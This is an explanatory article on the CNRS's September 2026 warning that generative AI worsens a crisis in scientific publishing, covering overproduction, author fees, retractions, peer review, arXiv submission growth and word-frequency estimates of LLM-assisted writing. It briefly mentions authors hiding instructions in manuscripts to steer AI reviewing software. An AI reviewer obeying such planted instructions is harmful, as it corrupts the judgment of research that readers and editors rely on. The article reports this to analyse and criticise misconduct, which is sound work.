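# The CNRS warning that generative AI endangers scientific publishing

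## What the CNRS said in September 2026, and how scientific publishing works

Scientific publishing is the system through which researchers share their findings, have other researchers assess them, and leave a record for later work to build on. On 7 September 2026 the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), France's national public research organisation, warned that this system is in crisis and that fraudulent uses of generative AI are making the crisis worse. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, data or code on request; for text, it is usually a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The French technology site Clubic reported the warning that afternoon under a headline about the collapse of the world's scientific publications.

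The CNRS is one of the bigger suppliers and customers of the scientific publishing system it criticises. It was founded in 1939 and works in every scientific field. The CNRS (2025) reports a budget of €4 billion and 34,700 employees, 29,400 of them scientists. According to its *Organisation* (2026), the state supplies most of the money, and most of the 1,100 or so laboratories are joint units with a university or another research institution. In its welcome brochure for new staff, the CNRS (2026) attributes 55,000 publications to the laboratories under its authority. It also pays publishers' fees and judges its own researchers partly on what they publish.

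### Who speaks in the article

The CNRS's warning, *When AI threatens the very foundations of scientific knowledge*, is a corporate news article. It draws on interviews with four people, cites some figures from other sources, and describes what the CNRS is doing about the problem. It presents no new study or measurement, so its value as evidence depends on what the four interviewees know and on the research behind the figures.

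Guillaume Cabanac, a professor at the University of Toulouse, looks for fraudulent papers. The journal *Nature* named him one of its ten scientists of the year in 2021, and several publishers have since asked for help from him or others who do the same work. He finds AI-written text hard to tell from human writing, so he searches for phrases that authors forgot to delete, such as "As an AI...", the start of a chatbot's reply. He calls such a phrase a smoking gun. It is good proof that a particular paper contains AI-written text, but counting these phrases is a poor way to estimate how many papers do, because the search misses authors who reread their manuscripts and remove them.

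Claudine Pique directs the CNRS's Mission for Scientific Integrity, the office that has handled reports of misconduct since 2018, and Lucienne Letellier is its scientific officer. Both condemn using AI in research without declaring it, but neither objects to its use as such. They have received "several" reports of undeclared AI writing, but the CNRS does not give an exact number.

Alain Schuhl, the fourth speaker, appears in the article as the former deputy CEO for science. His term ended in late July 2026, and the CNRS (2026) appointed Sandrine Sagan to the post from 1 August. In the article, Schuhl defends policies he helped to run while in office.

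No publisher speaks, nor does any researcher who thinks the crisis is overstated. The four do disagree about the remedy. Schuhl and Cabanac think the CNRS's reform of how it assesses its researchers is already changing what people publish. Letellier doubts that one organisation can achieve much while the pressure to publish persists everywhere else.

On the day the article was published, a two-day conference on reforming research assessment opened at CNRS headquarters in Paris, according to the programme of CoARA (2026), an international coalition for such reform. The CNRS was one of the hosts, and its article announces the conference and spends much of its length on assessment reform. The CNRS can be right about the problem while promoting a remedy, but its interest in reform is a reason to expect the article to focus on the causes that reform would address.

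### The argument

The CNRS opens with three kinds of misconduct that it says are already happening: scientific data invented from scratch, instructions hidden in a manuscript for the machines that will evaluate it, and a computer-generated picture of a rat with an enormous penis. It argues that scientific publishing already suffers from overproduction and a long run of retractions, the notices by which publishers disown articles they have published, and that AI fraud is serious mainly because it adds to both problems.

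The speakers blame money and careers. Many journals now charge authors for each article they accept, and Schuhl complains that this gives publishers a strong incentive to want one piece of work split into several papers. Pique blames the way institutions judge scientists, since people whose careers depend on articles will focus on producing them. On this account, generative AI makes it easier to do what many people already had reasons to do.

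In one passage the CNRS goes further and writes of an "AI-driven overproduction of articles", which suggests that AI caused the surplus. This is harder to defend than the milder claim that AI aggravates a surplus with other origins. The CNRS had earlier reported that the main bibliographic databases grew by nearly half between 2016 and 2020, before chatbots that could draft a paper reached the public.

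Cabanac compares scientific knowledge to a wall in which each finding is a brick, and each retraction leaves a gap that weakens the bricks above it. Honest researchers may have relied on a faulty article before anyone exposed it. He therefore proposes "chain retraction", which means reassessing the articles that cite a retracted article and, where necessary, retracting those too.

How alarming the image is depends on how much the citing articles rely on the retracted one. If an article mentions it in the introduction as one of a dozen examples of interest in a topic, the retraction doesn't affect the findings. But an article that pooled its data with those of five other trials to estimate the effect of a drug may lose its result. A count of citing articles does not distinguish between these cases.

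The weakest part of the CNRS's case is the link between AI and the fake articles that get published. The CNRS states that "all or at least a part" of the fake articles come from AI, which could mean almost any share, and it cites no source. Its retraction figures are from 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and an article has to be written, reviewed, published and investigated before a publisher retracts it, so those figures can reflect little of the effect language models have had since.

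The article then discusses remedies: software that checks bibliographies for retracted and non-existent works, assessment that gives less weight to publication counts, and journals that charge neither authors nor readers. It ends with public trust, where Letellier argues that at a time of disinformation, researchers have a greater duty than ever to act with integrity if they want to be heard.

### Clubic's headline and the CNRS's words

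Clubic published its report at 15:36 the same day. In *Le CNRS alerte sur l'IA générative*, Boero (2026) writes that generative AI "menace de faire s'effondrer" (threatens to cause the collapse of) the world's scientific publications. According to the summary under the headline, the drift in publishing has become uncontrollable.

In its English text, the CNRS writes that fraudulent uses of AI are "exacerbating the crisis", that overproduction undermines the quality of results, that a wall with a retracted brick in it "potentially becomes fragile", and that a cloud of discredit hangs over science. These phrases describe harm under way and a danger of more. The word "collapse" does not appear. None of the phrases is a forecast that publishing will stop working, and the CNRS gives no date or threshold for checking such a forecast.

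The CNRS's French title, *Quand l'IA menace l'édifice des connaissances scientifiques*, is closer to Boero's verb, because AI threatens the *édifice*, or building, of scientific knowledge, and a threatened building may fall down. The English translator moved the threat to the "very foundations", which is, if anything, stronger. However, the opening sentence in French makes the same measured claim as the English, that the cases are multiplying and making the crisis worse ("aggravant la crise"). A day later, the CNRS's own information service was also measured. Its two-sentence summary, LaLIST's *Quand l'IA menace l'édifice des connaissances scientifiques* (2026), mentions damage to the quality and reputation of research, then open science and assessment reform as responses.

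Boero's dramatic language does have precedents at the CNRS. In November 2025 the CNRS held its annual Open Science Day under a title that translates as "The announced death of scientific publications?". The programme, the CNRS's *La mort annoncée des publications scientifiques* (2025), had an opening session on a publishing system "à bout de souffle" (out of breath). The CNRS's report of that day, *Scientific publications* (2025), quotes Schuhl as saying that with generative AI "there are no longer any authors, reviewers or readers". "Collapse" is a reasonable description of how some people at the CNRS talk, but it overstates what the organisation published on 7 September.

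Clubic's headline also gives a different cause from the one most speakers gave at the CNRS in 2025 and 2026. Clubic blames generative AI for bringing down the system, while they blamed the way institutions reward and pay for publication. Vincent Larivière, a library science specialist at the University of Montreal, told the 2025 meeting that researchers publish too much and that the problem is political, with no technical fix. If he is right, even a perfect detector of AI text would leave most of the crisis unsolved.

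### How a manuscript becomes a published article

After finishing an experiment, a team of biologists writes a manuscript that sets out their question, method and results, discusses what the results mean, and lists the earlier works they rely on. They may then post it in an online repository such as arXiv or HAL, the French open archive. A preprint is a paper made public before other researchers have reviewed it. Repository staff may screen it for form and subject, but nobody outside the team has yet vouched for the findings.

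Next, the team submits the manuscript to a journal or, in fields such as computer science, often to a conference. An editor first rejects submissions that are off topic or plainly weak. For the rest, the editor has to find reviewers, usually two or three researchers in the same field, who judge whether the method is sound, whether the conclusions follow and whether the work adds anything. This process is called peer review, and journals seldom pay for it. Emmanuelle Jannès-Ober, who spoke for French public publishers at the 2025 meeting, said reviewing is voluntary work that brings the individual no return. She wants reviews published under the reviewer's name so that employers can give credit for them.

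Reviewers work from the manuscript. They may ask for the raw data, but they rarely have time to go through them and almost never repeat the experiment. They trust that the experiment happened. Peer review is therefore much better at catching bad reasoning than skillful fraud, and this was true long before generative AI could produce a plausible table of results.

The editor then accepts the manuscript, asks for changes or rejects it. A rejected manuscript usually goes to another journal, where an editor looks for new reviewers. Olivier Dumon, chief product officer of the publisher Elsevier, told the 2025 meeting that journals reject an article 2.6 times before one accepts it, as the CNRS reported. If that is an average, a successful article goes through 3.6 submissions, which would require about seven reviews with two reviewers each time. The real number is lower because editors reject many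 manuscripts without consulting reviewers. Still, additional manuscripts burden reviewers more than a count of published articles suggests. Weak manuscripts can take up the most reviewing time because they tend to go to the most journals.

Dumon also cited Elsevier's rejection rate of around 80% as a guarantee of quality. Lionel Maurel, who helps to direct the CNRS's policy on scientific publishing, replied that about 90% of preprints eventually appear in a journal. Both figures can be true, because a manuscript rejected by one journal can be published in another. Maurel concludes that peer review now determines only where a paper is published, not whether it is, and that publishers are selling prestige. This is a little overstated, since reviewers may improve a paper on its way from one journal to the next, and researchers who post preprints may be more confident of their work than those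 who do not. But his point is a serious one for fraud, because an editor who spots a fake and rejects it protects only one journal, and the sender can then try another.

Under the older subscription model, libraries pay for access, and readers without a subscription cannot read the articles. Under the author-pays model, articles are free to read, and the authors or their institution pay the publisher an article processing charge (APC). The publisher's income therefore rises with the number of articles it accepts. Diamond journals charge neither readers nor authors and rely on support from academic institutions.

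Other researchers can now cite the article, and these citations are also used to measure researchers and journals. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. A journal's impact factor is, roughly, the average number of citations in one year to the articles it published in the two years before. Employers and funders have used such bibliometric indicators to decide on hiring, promotion and grants. This gives researchers a reason to keep publishing, because publications bring citations, which help them get posts and money. Didier Torny, who studies the economics of publishing at the CNRS, said in 2025 that many authors do not even aim to be read, and that their articles exist to satisfy the algorithms that compute the indicators.

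When an article turns out to be badly wrong or fraudulent, the publisher can retract it by issuing a formal notice that nobody should rely on it. The article normally stays online with a mark on it, and the articles that cite it stay as they were. Retraction can take years. In *Signalement d'articles scientifiques non fiables par traque de marqueurs de Fake Science*, a talk at the CNRS, Cabanac (2023) gave the example of a paper made at least partly with MathGen, a program that strings together meaningless mathematics. The paper was reported on 3 March 2021 and retracted on 17 August 2023, almost two and a half years later. MathGen is much cruder than a language model, but its output still passed for a contribution to mathematics. In November 2026, according to LaLIST's *Les articles de recherche erronés devraient être rétractés plus rapidement* (2026), the US National Academies urged journals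 to assess a complaint within four weeks.

### Where generative AI enters, and what counts as fraud

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word is most likely to come next and adding a word. This produces fluent prose on almost any subject, but it doesn't guarantee that a sentence is true or that a reference leads to a real work. The developer has to add other training or tools for that, or the author has to check.

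Researchers can use such systems at nearly every stage of a paper. Chatila (2025), in *Enjeux éthiques de l'Intelligence Artificielle générative pour la recherche scientifique*, lists analyzing and summarizing documents, producing synthetic data, programming, writing papers and grant proposals, and evaluating other people's papers. He says the systems are attractive because they save time and multiply scientific output. The same kind of software can therefore write a manuscript and then review it, which gives authors an incentive to hide instructions to the reviewing software.

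Most of these uses are legitimate. To say which are fraudulent, research institutions start from three long-established offences, which the CNRS defines as follows:

- Fabrication is the production of false data or results.
- Falsification is the manipulation of data, materials, equipment, processes or images, or the deliberate omission of data or results.
- Plagiarism is the use of another person's work, data or text without their knowledge and without proper credit.

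In a document on research integrity, the CNRS describes a wide "zone grise" (grey area) around these. It consists of questionable practices, including some dubious conduct in publishing.

Some misuses of generative AI fit the old list better than others. Someone who asks a chatbot for patient measurements and reports them as real has committed fabrication, just as if they had invented the numbers themselves. Hidden instructions to an AI reviewer are harder to classify, because they corrupt the judgment of the paper without falsifying results or stealing text. Undeclared AI writing is also hard to place, because plagiarism means taking another person's work. Pique and Letellier address undeclared AI writing through a duty to disclose, and the author remains responsible for every line.

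Overproduction is even further from fraud. A researcher who splits one honest study into three thin papers has invented nothing, and many of the articles the speakers complain about are of this kind. The CNRS is therefore complaining about both fraud and overproduction. Generative AI can add to both, but a measure against one may not reduce the other.

### What "collapse" could mean

Neither Clubic's headline nor the talk of death and exhaustion at the 2025 meeting includes a definition. A journal system has no single point of collapse, so claims that it is close to collapse can't be tested until someone specifies what would fail. The material above suggests three possible failures.

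Researchers could produce more papers than reviewers can judge. At the 2025 meeting, Larivière gave a talk on the possible end of reviewers, titled "La fin annoncée des relecteurs et relectrices ?". Evidence of such an overload would be editors who cannot find reviewers, longer waits, and journals accepting articles without a competent review. A rise in submissions alone would not prove it, since editors can reject more papers before sending them to reviewers, and software may take over some of the checking.

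The fear behind Cabanac's wall is that readers could become unable to rely on the published record. Whether this happens depends on the share of articles that are false, how many sound-looking articles rest on them, and whether readers can tell the difference. A field with many worthless papers may still function if its specialists know which journals and laboratories to ignore. Outsiders, including doctors, officials and anyone who asks a chatbot to summarise the literature, are in a worse position.

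Finally, the costs could grow beyond what institutions can afford. The CNRS stresses the rise in publication fees, but it spent only a little over €3 million on them in 2020, less than 0.1% of a €4 billion budget. Fees of that size can waste public money without threatening any institution's solvency. Institutions also pay for subscriptions and for the hours their researchers spend reviewing, which don't appear on any publisher's invoice.

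## Why the number of papers and the fees were already rising

Researchers and publishers had reasons to produce more articles long before chatbots could write them. Employers and funders count articles, so researchers publish more. "We publish more because we're actually encouraged to on an individual basis", Larivière said at the Open Science Day in November 2025, according to the CNRS. In *Les publications scientifiques à l’heure de l’IA*, David Rochefort, a specialist in academic journals at the CNRS, told Larrouqué that grants for individual projects add to the pressure because researchers have to show what they produced with the money.

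*The Revenue of Finance Journals* (2025) notes that publishers paid per article gain from volume too. Printed journals had limited space, which gave editors a reason to be selective. Beigel, Brockington and colleagues (2025), in *The Drain of Scientific Publishing*, argue that online publishing removed this limit. They also describe "cascade" policies, under which a publisher tries to place a paper rejected by one of its journals in another, so it may still collect a fee. *Academic publishing as a public good* (2026), an essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber, warns that per-article fees undermine the journals' role as gatekeepers.

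Authors and publishers can both gain when one study is split into several papers, a practice known as salami slicing. Suppose a hospital team has measured patients' sleep, diet and blood pressure. It could report everything in one article or write a separate article on each. Three articles would put three entries on each author's CV. The average fee on record for the CNRS in 2020 was €2,080, according to OpenAPC's *Couperin.org provides 2020 APC expenditures for CNRS* (2023), so at that price the publisher would receive €6,240 for the three. With two reviewers per article, the journals would need six reviews instead of two.

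Authors choose to split one study into several papers, and publishers gain by not objecting. Schuhl blames publishers' fees for this, but fees can also discourage it, since a team that pays for each article from its own budget has a reason to write one instead of three. In a journal funded by subscriptions, splitting a study costs the authors nothing. Schuhl gives no figure for how common the practice is.

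### How many papers there are

The CNRS's report on the Open Science Day gives 3 million new publications for 2023, but its later article, of September 2026, gives 4.5 million. The report also gives nearly 5 million articles for 2025, which it calls "unpublished", presumably a mistranslation of a French word for "new". The report's two figures would mean that output grew by about two-thirds in two years.

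The totals differ because the databases cover different publications. No index covers every journal, as Rochefort explained to Larrouqué, and the two best known, Elsevier's Scopus and Clarivate's Web of Science, are selective. *The Strain on Scientific Publishing*, a study by Mark Hanson and three colleagues that first appeared in 2023, uses both, and INRAE's *Scientific publishing under strain* (2023) gives the study's totals. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Drop in number of scientific articles published worldwide* (2025) uses only Web of Science. The US government's count, NCSES's *Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field*, uses Scopus but covers only science and engineering, and it excludes journals and proceedings that lack substantive peer review.

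Other counts are broader. Figures in *Gold OA continues to drive open access growth as the market matures*, from the publishers' trade association STM, imply a total of about 4.5 million for 2025. *The State of Papers, Retractions, and Preprints* (2025) uses data from Crossref, a registry where publishers record many kinds of document, including preprints.

| Source | What it counts | Earlier total | Later total |
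|---|---|---|---|
| INRAE, on Hanson's study | Articles in Scopus and Web of Science | 1.9 million (2016) | 2.8 million (2022) |
| Pesquisa FAPESP | Articles, reviews and proceedings papers in Web of Science | 3.06 million (2021) | 2.77 million (2023) |
| NCSES | Science and engineering articles in Scopus, filtered | 2.2 million (2014) | 3.3 million (2023) |
| STM | Journal articles, reviews and conference papers | not given | about 4.5 million (2025) |
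| *The State of Papers, Retractions, and Preprints* | Publications registered with Crossref | 2.28 million (2004) | 10.12 million (2024) |

The CNRS's figure of 3 million articles is close to the Scopus and Web of Science counts, while its figures of 4.5 million and nearly 5 million are closer to STM's. If the two larger figures were counted the same way, output grew by about 5% a year between 2023 and 2025. The choice of total also affects how common fraud appears, because the CNRS compares the same roughly 10,000 retractions with both totals for 2023. That gives one retraction per 300 articles using the smaller total, or one per 450 using the larger.

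Hanson and colleagues found that the number of papers rose by 47% in six years, or 6.6% a year. The CNRS dates this growth to 2016–2020, but *Excessive growth in the number of scientific publications*, the post by Pier and Romary that it cites, describes a study that runs to 2022. Even so, nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT.

According to the CNRS, the number of scientists grew by 16% over the same period, which would mean about 27% more papers per scientist. Beigel and colleagues find that papers per researcher almost doubled between 1996 and 2022, but all four researchers behind the Hanson study also signed that paper, so the two are not independent. Frontiers, one of the publishers whose growth the Hanson study examined, disputed its figures. Pier and Romary checked the article counts in OpenAlex, an open database, and found the same trends. The number of scientists is harder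 to establish, and the Hanson study relies partly on the number of new PhD graduates, which is a rough guide to how many people do research.

Growth on this scale also began before the author-pays model, though charging authors may have sped it up. The CNRS puts world output in the 1980s at one million articles, and a rise from there to nearly five million in 2025 is about 4% a year. For much of that time, subscriptions paid for most journals.

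### Which publishers grew

About half of the new papers in Hanson's study came from large traditional publishers such as Elsevier and Wiley, which raised their output by roughly 61% between 2013 and 2022, according to the University of Exeter, where Hanson works. They did so mainly by adding journals. Most of the rest came from newer open-access companies such as MDPI, Frontiers and Hindawi, which relied on special issues, collections of articles on one theme, traditionally from a conference or on a pressing subject.

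MDPI published 36,000 articles in 2017 and 167,000 in 2020, according to an analysis by Paolo Crosetto, one of Hanson's co-authors, cited in *What is wrong with MDPI* (2024). Between 2016 and 2020, the number of special-issue papers multiplied by 7.5 and turnaround times halved. Crosetto considered the speed an asset in itself. Pier and Romary are more concerned that the times became so uniform. Manuscripts that are hard to review normally take much longer than the rest, but at MDPI, Frontiers and Hindawi these slow cases had largely disappeared by 2022. This is a good reason to suspect that the reviewing was careless, though it does not prove it.

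*Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access* (Matthias, Schares and colleagues, 2026) found that the newer companies' output later fell, by 17.4% at MDPI between 2022 and 2024 and by 29.7% at Frontiers in 2023 alone. It suggests that scandals over paper mills and Web of Science's removal of journals in March 2023 may have contributed. Those removals may also account for part of the fall in the Web of Science total.

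Submissions are now growing much faster than published articles did before 2022. Springer Nature received 3.1 million submissions in 2025, over 30% more than the year before, and published 539,000 primary research articles, according to Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature 2025 Annual Report highlights open access growth and AI investment*. Some papers may be counted more than once because they were sent to several of its journals. The timing of the increase is consistent with an effect of generative AI, but we can't separate that effect from other causes using the total alone.

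### What the CNRS and France pay

The fee figures in the CNRS's 2026 article are several years old. The article says the CNRS paid €1.8 million in 2017 and over €3 million in 2020, an increase of about 19% a year. Schuhl had already given these figures in *Publication costs*, a CNRS interview that Digital Scholarship quoted in July 2023. He also said the CNRS had paid nearly €1.3 million in other charges, such as fees for colour images and extra pages.

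OpenAPC, a German-run database of fees that institutions have paid, shows slower growth. OpenAPC's *Couperin.org provides additional APC data for the CNRS* (2019) records €1.91 million for 1,077 articles in 2017. The figure for 2020 is €2.43 million for 1,167 articles, an increase of about 8% a year. Over the three years, the number of articles rose by 8% and the average fee by 17%, so higher prices contributed more than extra papers. The CNRS may have counted invoices that OpenAPC lacks, but the gap makes the 19% figure uncertain.

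The projections for France come from *Study of APC Costs for France* (2022), which Blanchard, Thierry and van der Graaf wrote for the research ministry. They assembled data on articles by authors in France from 2013 to 2020, worked out which ones had involved a fee, and estimated the missing prices. They found that total fees had tripled in seven years to €30.1 million, mainly because of the growth of "gold" journals, which make every article free to read. Hybrid journals sell subscriptions and charge authors who want their own article to be free. Blanchard and colleagues calculate that without the growth in gold articles, the total would have risen by 69%.

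If the trends in the model continued, France would pay €50.6 million in 2030. This is an increase of about 5% a year, far below the pace of 2013–2020. The CNRS introduces the figure with the words "At this rate", just after describing the rise in its own spending from 2017 to 2020. That rise was 19% a year, and at that rate France would pay about €165 million in 2030. The CNRS's wording therefore hides the sharp slowdown that the €50 million figure assumes.

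The CNRS's "close to 200 million" is higher than any estimate in the study. Blanchard and colleagues put the theoretical limit at €168.7 million, assuming that 90% of articles with a corresponding author in France carry a fee and the rest appear in journals that charge nobody. If every journal charged authors, the total would be about €187 million, which may be where the CNRS's figure comes from. The researchers also modelled a rapid shift to gold journals, which would cost €68.7 million in 2030, and a shift towards free repositories, which would cost €38.5 million.

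Schuhl objects that €200 million is far more than subscriptions cost, but libraries could in principle stop paying for subscriptions if every article were free to read. Blanchard and colleagues expect French subscriptions to cost €97.5 million in 2030. Adding €50.6 million in fees brings the cost of the current mixture to about €148 million, and the ceiling of €168.7 million is only 14% higher. France would save the subscription money only if the rest of the world's articles became free too.

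The CNRS would fare much worse than France as a whole. Rousset (2023), who runs its open research data department, estimated that subscriptions and fees together cost it about €14 million in 2017. She counted 13,500 articles a year with a corresponding author at the CNRS. At €3,000 each, publishing them would cost €40.5 million, almost three times as much. An author-pays system moves costs from institutions that mostly read papers to those that publish a lot, such as the CNRS.

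Couperin, the consortium that negotiates with publishers for French institutions, has tracked actual spending since those projections. According to its *Bilan de l’enquête APC 2025* (2026), the institutions that responded paid €9.49 million in 2020, €13.22 million in 2023 and €11.71 million in 2024. The survey is far from complete, since Blanchard and colleagues' estimate for 2020 was three times as high. Under national agreements with Elsevier, Wiley and PLOS, institutions pay for publishing in advance and the individual fees disappear from their accounts, so the fall in 2024 does not show that publishing became cheaper. The average fee in the survey rose from about €1,900 in 2020 to €2,600 in 2024.

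The increase worldwide is much steeper. Matthias and colleagues estimate that authors and institutions paid 14 large publishers $0.93 billion in 2019 and $3.74 billion in 2025, both in 2025 prices. The number of articles that carried a fee grew by 238%, and the average fee by about 19% after inflation. The total number of articles published worldwide grew far more slowly than the number with fees, so most of the extra spending reflects a change in who pays rather than additional articles. The estimate uses list prices without discounts, which makes it too high, but it also leaves out Taylor & Francis, one of the largest publishers. Two of the researchers have a financial interest in a lawsuit over fees against four of the publishers they studied.

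### The case for charging authors

The main argument for author-pays publishing is that anyone can read the result without a subscription, including a doctor in a small hospital or a researcher at a poor university. Gold articles made up 44% of world output in 2025, nearly two million papers, according to STM, which attributes this to years of investment by publishers, institutions and funders. A fee per article is also easier to see than the price of a subscription bundle, which publishers have often kept secret under non-disclosure agreements. And unlike a fixed subscription budget, fees bring in more money to handle papers when researchers write more of them.

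Journals that charge authors still have reasons not to accept everything. A journal that publishes bad papers may lose its reputation and then its paying authors. Frontiers' estimated fee income fell by a quarter in 2023, when its output dropped. Selective journals can also charge more. According to Couperin, French institutions paid an average of €5,690 in 2024 for an article in *Nature Communications* and €2,345 for one in *Scientific Reports*, a less selective journal from the same publisher.

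In the CNRS's interview, Schuhl replies that the author-pays model replaces unequal access to reading with unequal access to publishing, because only well-funded teams can choose where they publish. Many publishers waive or reduce fees for some authors, but they release little data on how often. The yearly article quotas in agreements between universities and publishers also run out, and according to Crooked Timber, authors may learn this by email around October.

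Price competition among journals is also weak. Matthias and colleagues found that the median gold journal charged $2,160 in 2025, but the median gold article appeared in a journal charging about $2,900. Authors whose library pays the fee have little reason to look for a cheaper journal, and publishing in a famous journal does more for their careers.

### The debate at the Open Science Day

At the 2025 meeting, Maurel called prestige "a commodity of infinite value" and said that fees bear no relation to the service publishers provide. Beigel and colleagues report that the four largest commercial publishers have kept margins above 30% in each of the last five years, which is evidence for his view. The difference between the two Nature-branded fees is weaker evidence, because a selective journal also has to pay editors to handle all the papers it rejects, which bring in no fee. Maurel called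 the author-pays model an "easy solution" that amplified previously marginal problems.

Larivière called overproduction political, meaning that institutions choose to reward volume and could choose otherwise. Elsevier's Dumon was more hopeful about technology and praised an AI tool that finds suitable reviewers. Beigel and colleagues, including Larivière, argue that faster reviewing would just produce more papers and more profit. The growth in papers before 2022 supports Larivière's view of the cause. Technology could still matter, though, because a tool that makes papers easier to write could increase output even if the rewards stayed the same.

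Rochefort agrees with much of this diagnosis but doubts that anyone can reduce the number of publications. He asked Larrouqué how, and by what criteria, one could stop a researcher from publishing or founding a journal. He would rather build institutions that reward good practice.

Schuhl gave AI a larger role when he said that it leaves no authors, reviewers or readers. Torny's talk at the same meeting offered some evidence for this. In the CNRS programme, he argues that leftover prompts or absurd figures in published articles show that no human read them properly, and that such articles have become more common since generative AI spread. Like the chatbot phrases Cabanac looks for, these cases prove little about the system as a whole. Schuhl's later remarks are also hard to reconcile with his claim, because they assume that scientists still write papers. In September 2026 he told the CNRS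 that its assessment reform had encouraged its scientists to publish only work of real interest.

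## How generative AI makes papers cheaper to produce

Career rewards and publishers' fees explain why people want more papers, but the number researchers write also depends on how long each one takes. Generative AI saves a great deal of time on writing and much less on work with patients, animals or laboratory equipment.

### From idea to manuscript

Suppose the hospital team in the earlier example is only starting its study of sleep, diet and blood pressure. It needs a research question, and a chatbot can propose dozens and summarise what earlier studies found. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 028*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, that the research tool Elicit can now repeat a literature search every day or week and return what is new. The team still has to judge which question is worth studying.

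A clinical research team has to recruit patients, obtain their consent and take measurements, and AI does little to speed this up. A team that works from an existing database can skip this stage, and pure mathematics doesn't have it. Avasthi (2026), in a blog post about arXiv, argues that researchers with AI agents or automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months.

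Generative AI has made data analysis much faster. Gault (2026), a journalist at the technology site 404 Media, reports that researchers use language models to go through huge data sets, write code and design parts of experiments. The same code can draw the graphs. But at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one comparison in twenty will appear significant when there is no real effect, and a model can run hundreds of comparisons in an afternoon. Someone still has to decide beforehand which comparisons count and check the code for errors, such as dropping half the patients.

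Writing has probably changed the most. Spinak's *The Future of the Scientific Article in the Age of AI* describes a Google system called PaperOrchestra that turns laboratory notes into a complete manuscript in 40 minutes. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, a 2026 review, describes language models as useful for the more modest tasks of editing, restructuring and drafting abstracts, but warns against mistaking fluency for scientific value. It cites a finding that abstracts written by ChatGPT were more readable than the originals but worse in overall quality.

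Tools such as OpenScholar reduce the risk of invented references by linking each statement to a passage in a real work. The author still has to check that the passage supports the statement.

How much this adds to output depends on the field. Writing up a three-year clinical trial a month faster barely changes how many trials a team can publish, but saving a month matters a great deal when the data already exist and writing may be most of the work.

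### The second doubling at arXiv

Many papers on arXiv come from mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics, where research often requires no measurements. If AI makes papers easier to write, submissions should therefore rise early in these fields. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, that September submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in 2026.

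Annual growth rose from about 10% to 40%. At the old pace, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, nearly 16,000 fewer than it did. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a new record of 42,152 in October.

arXiv's monthly total rose by far more in the two years after September 2024 than in the eight years before. ChatGPT had already been available for almost two years by then, which suggests that later, more capable tools mattered more than the first chatbots. However, three counts are too few to show exactly when the growth sped up.

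Boboris names AI tools as one of the drivers and says repositories are receiving more submissions per author each month. This is more consistent with papers becoming easier to produce than with an influx of new researchers. But submissions include papers that moderators later reject, and arXiv says many of the new ones fall short of its standards, so the increase doesn't mean that arXiv has twice as much good work to post.

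Submissions rose most steeply in cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, where they grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories doubled, according to Avasthi. (Gault gives the sixfold growth for computer science as a whole, but Torres and 闻乐 (2026), who also worked from arXiv's post, give it for the AI category.) Part of the growth in cs.AI must come from more people doing research on AI. But that is a poor explanation for the doubling in other categories, which a tool that helps authors in every field explains better.

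### Estimating AI use from vocabulary

Submission counts don't show how many papers were written with AI's help. Many authors don't disclose it, and software that tries to detect it in single papers is unreliable. The share of such papers is easier to estimate across a whole literature, because language models overuse certain words.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) uses a method borrowed from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers calculated how often each word appeared each year in 15.1 million English-language biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict each word's frequency in 2024 if chatbots had never come out, and compared the prediction with its actual frequency.

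In 2024, the word "delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. It was one of 454 words used far more than expected that year, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of writing about COVID-19. Nearly all the 2021 words described subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while nearly all the 2024 words were matters of style, such as "crucial" and "notably". A new disease or discovery would not lead thousands of unrelated authors to adopt the same stylistic words.

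In 2024, the share of abstracts containing a more common word, "potential", was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, so a language model had probably worked on at least 52 of every 1,000 abstracts. The excess was 13.4 points for abstracts containing any of ten common words, and 13.6 points for a separate list of 291 rarer ones. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two to get 13.5%, or at least 200,000 papers a year. The true share is higher, because some abstracts written or edited with a chatbot contain none of the listed words.

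A newer calculation puts the share of LLM-assisted papers a good deal higher. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) improved the method and applied it to the full text of almost 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. On the earlier trend, for example, 33% of abstracts in December 2025 should have contained the word "these", but 50% did. From that gap, the older method would estimate that at least 17% of abstracts were LLM-assisted.

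That misses the abstracts that went through a language model but would have contained "these" anyway. Out of 100 abstracts, 33 would have had the word regardless, so AI could add it to only 67, and it added it to 17 of them. If AI put "these" into every abstract it touched, it must have touched 17 out of 67, or 25%. If it sometimes left the word out, it must have touched more. In general, where *p* is the expected share of texts with the word and *q* the observed share:

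minimum share touched by AI = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

The researchers then replaced the single word with a long list, chosen so that almost every AI-edited text contains at least one word from it. This brings the minimum close to the true value. If the list were too long, nearly every human text would also contain a listed word, and there would be no difference left to measure. In simulations with a known true value, the method came within two percentage points of it.

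| Period | Abstracts with signs of AI use | Full papers with signs of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9% | 19% |
| 2024 | 31% | 52% |
| 2025 | 53% | 77% |
| December 2025 | 68% | 89% |

These figures depend on a guess about how people would have written in 2025 without chatbots, which becomes less reliable each year. Some people now pick up chatbot vocabulary from reading it, which would make the estimate of AI use too high, while others avoid words known to be typical of chatbots, which would make it too low. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that their result is close to that of a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of researchers said they used AI for help with writing. The sample may also be unusual, because it contains only open-access papers. Kobak and colleagues had found stronger signs of AI in journals from MDPI and Frontiers, both open-access publishers, than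 in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*.

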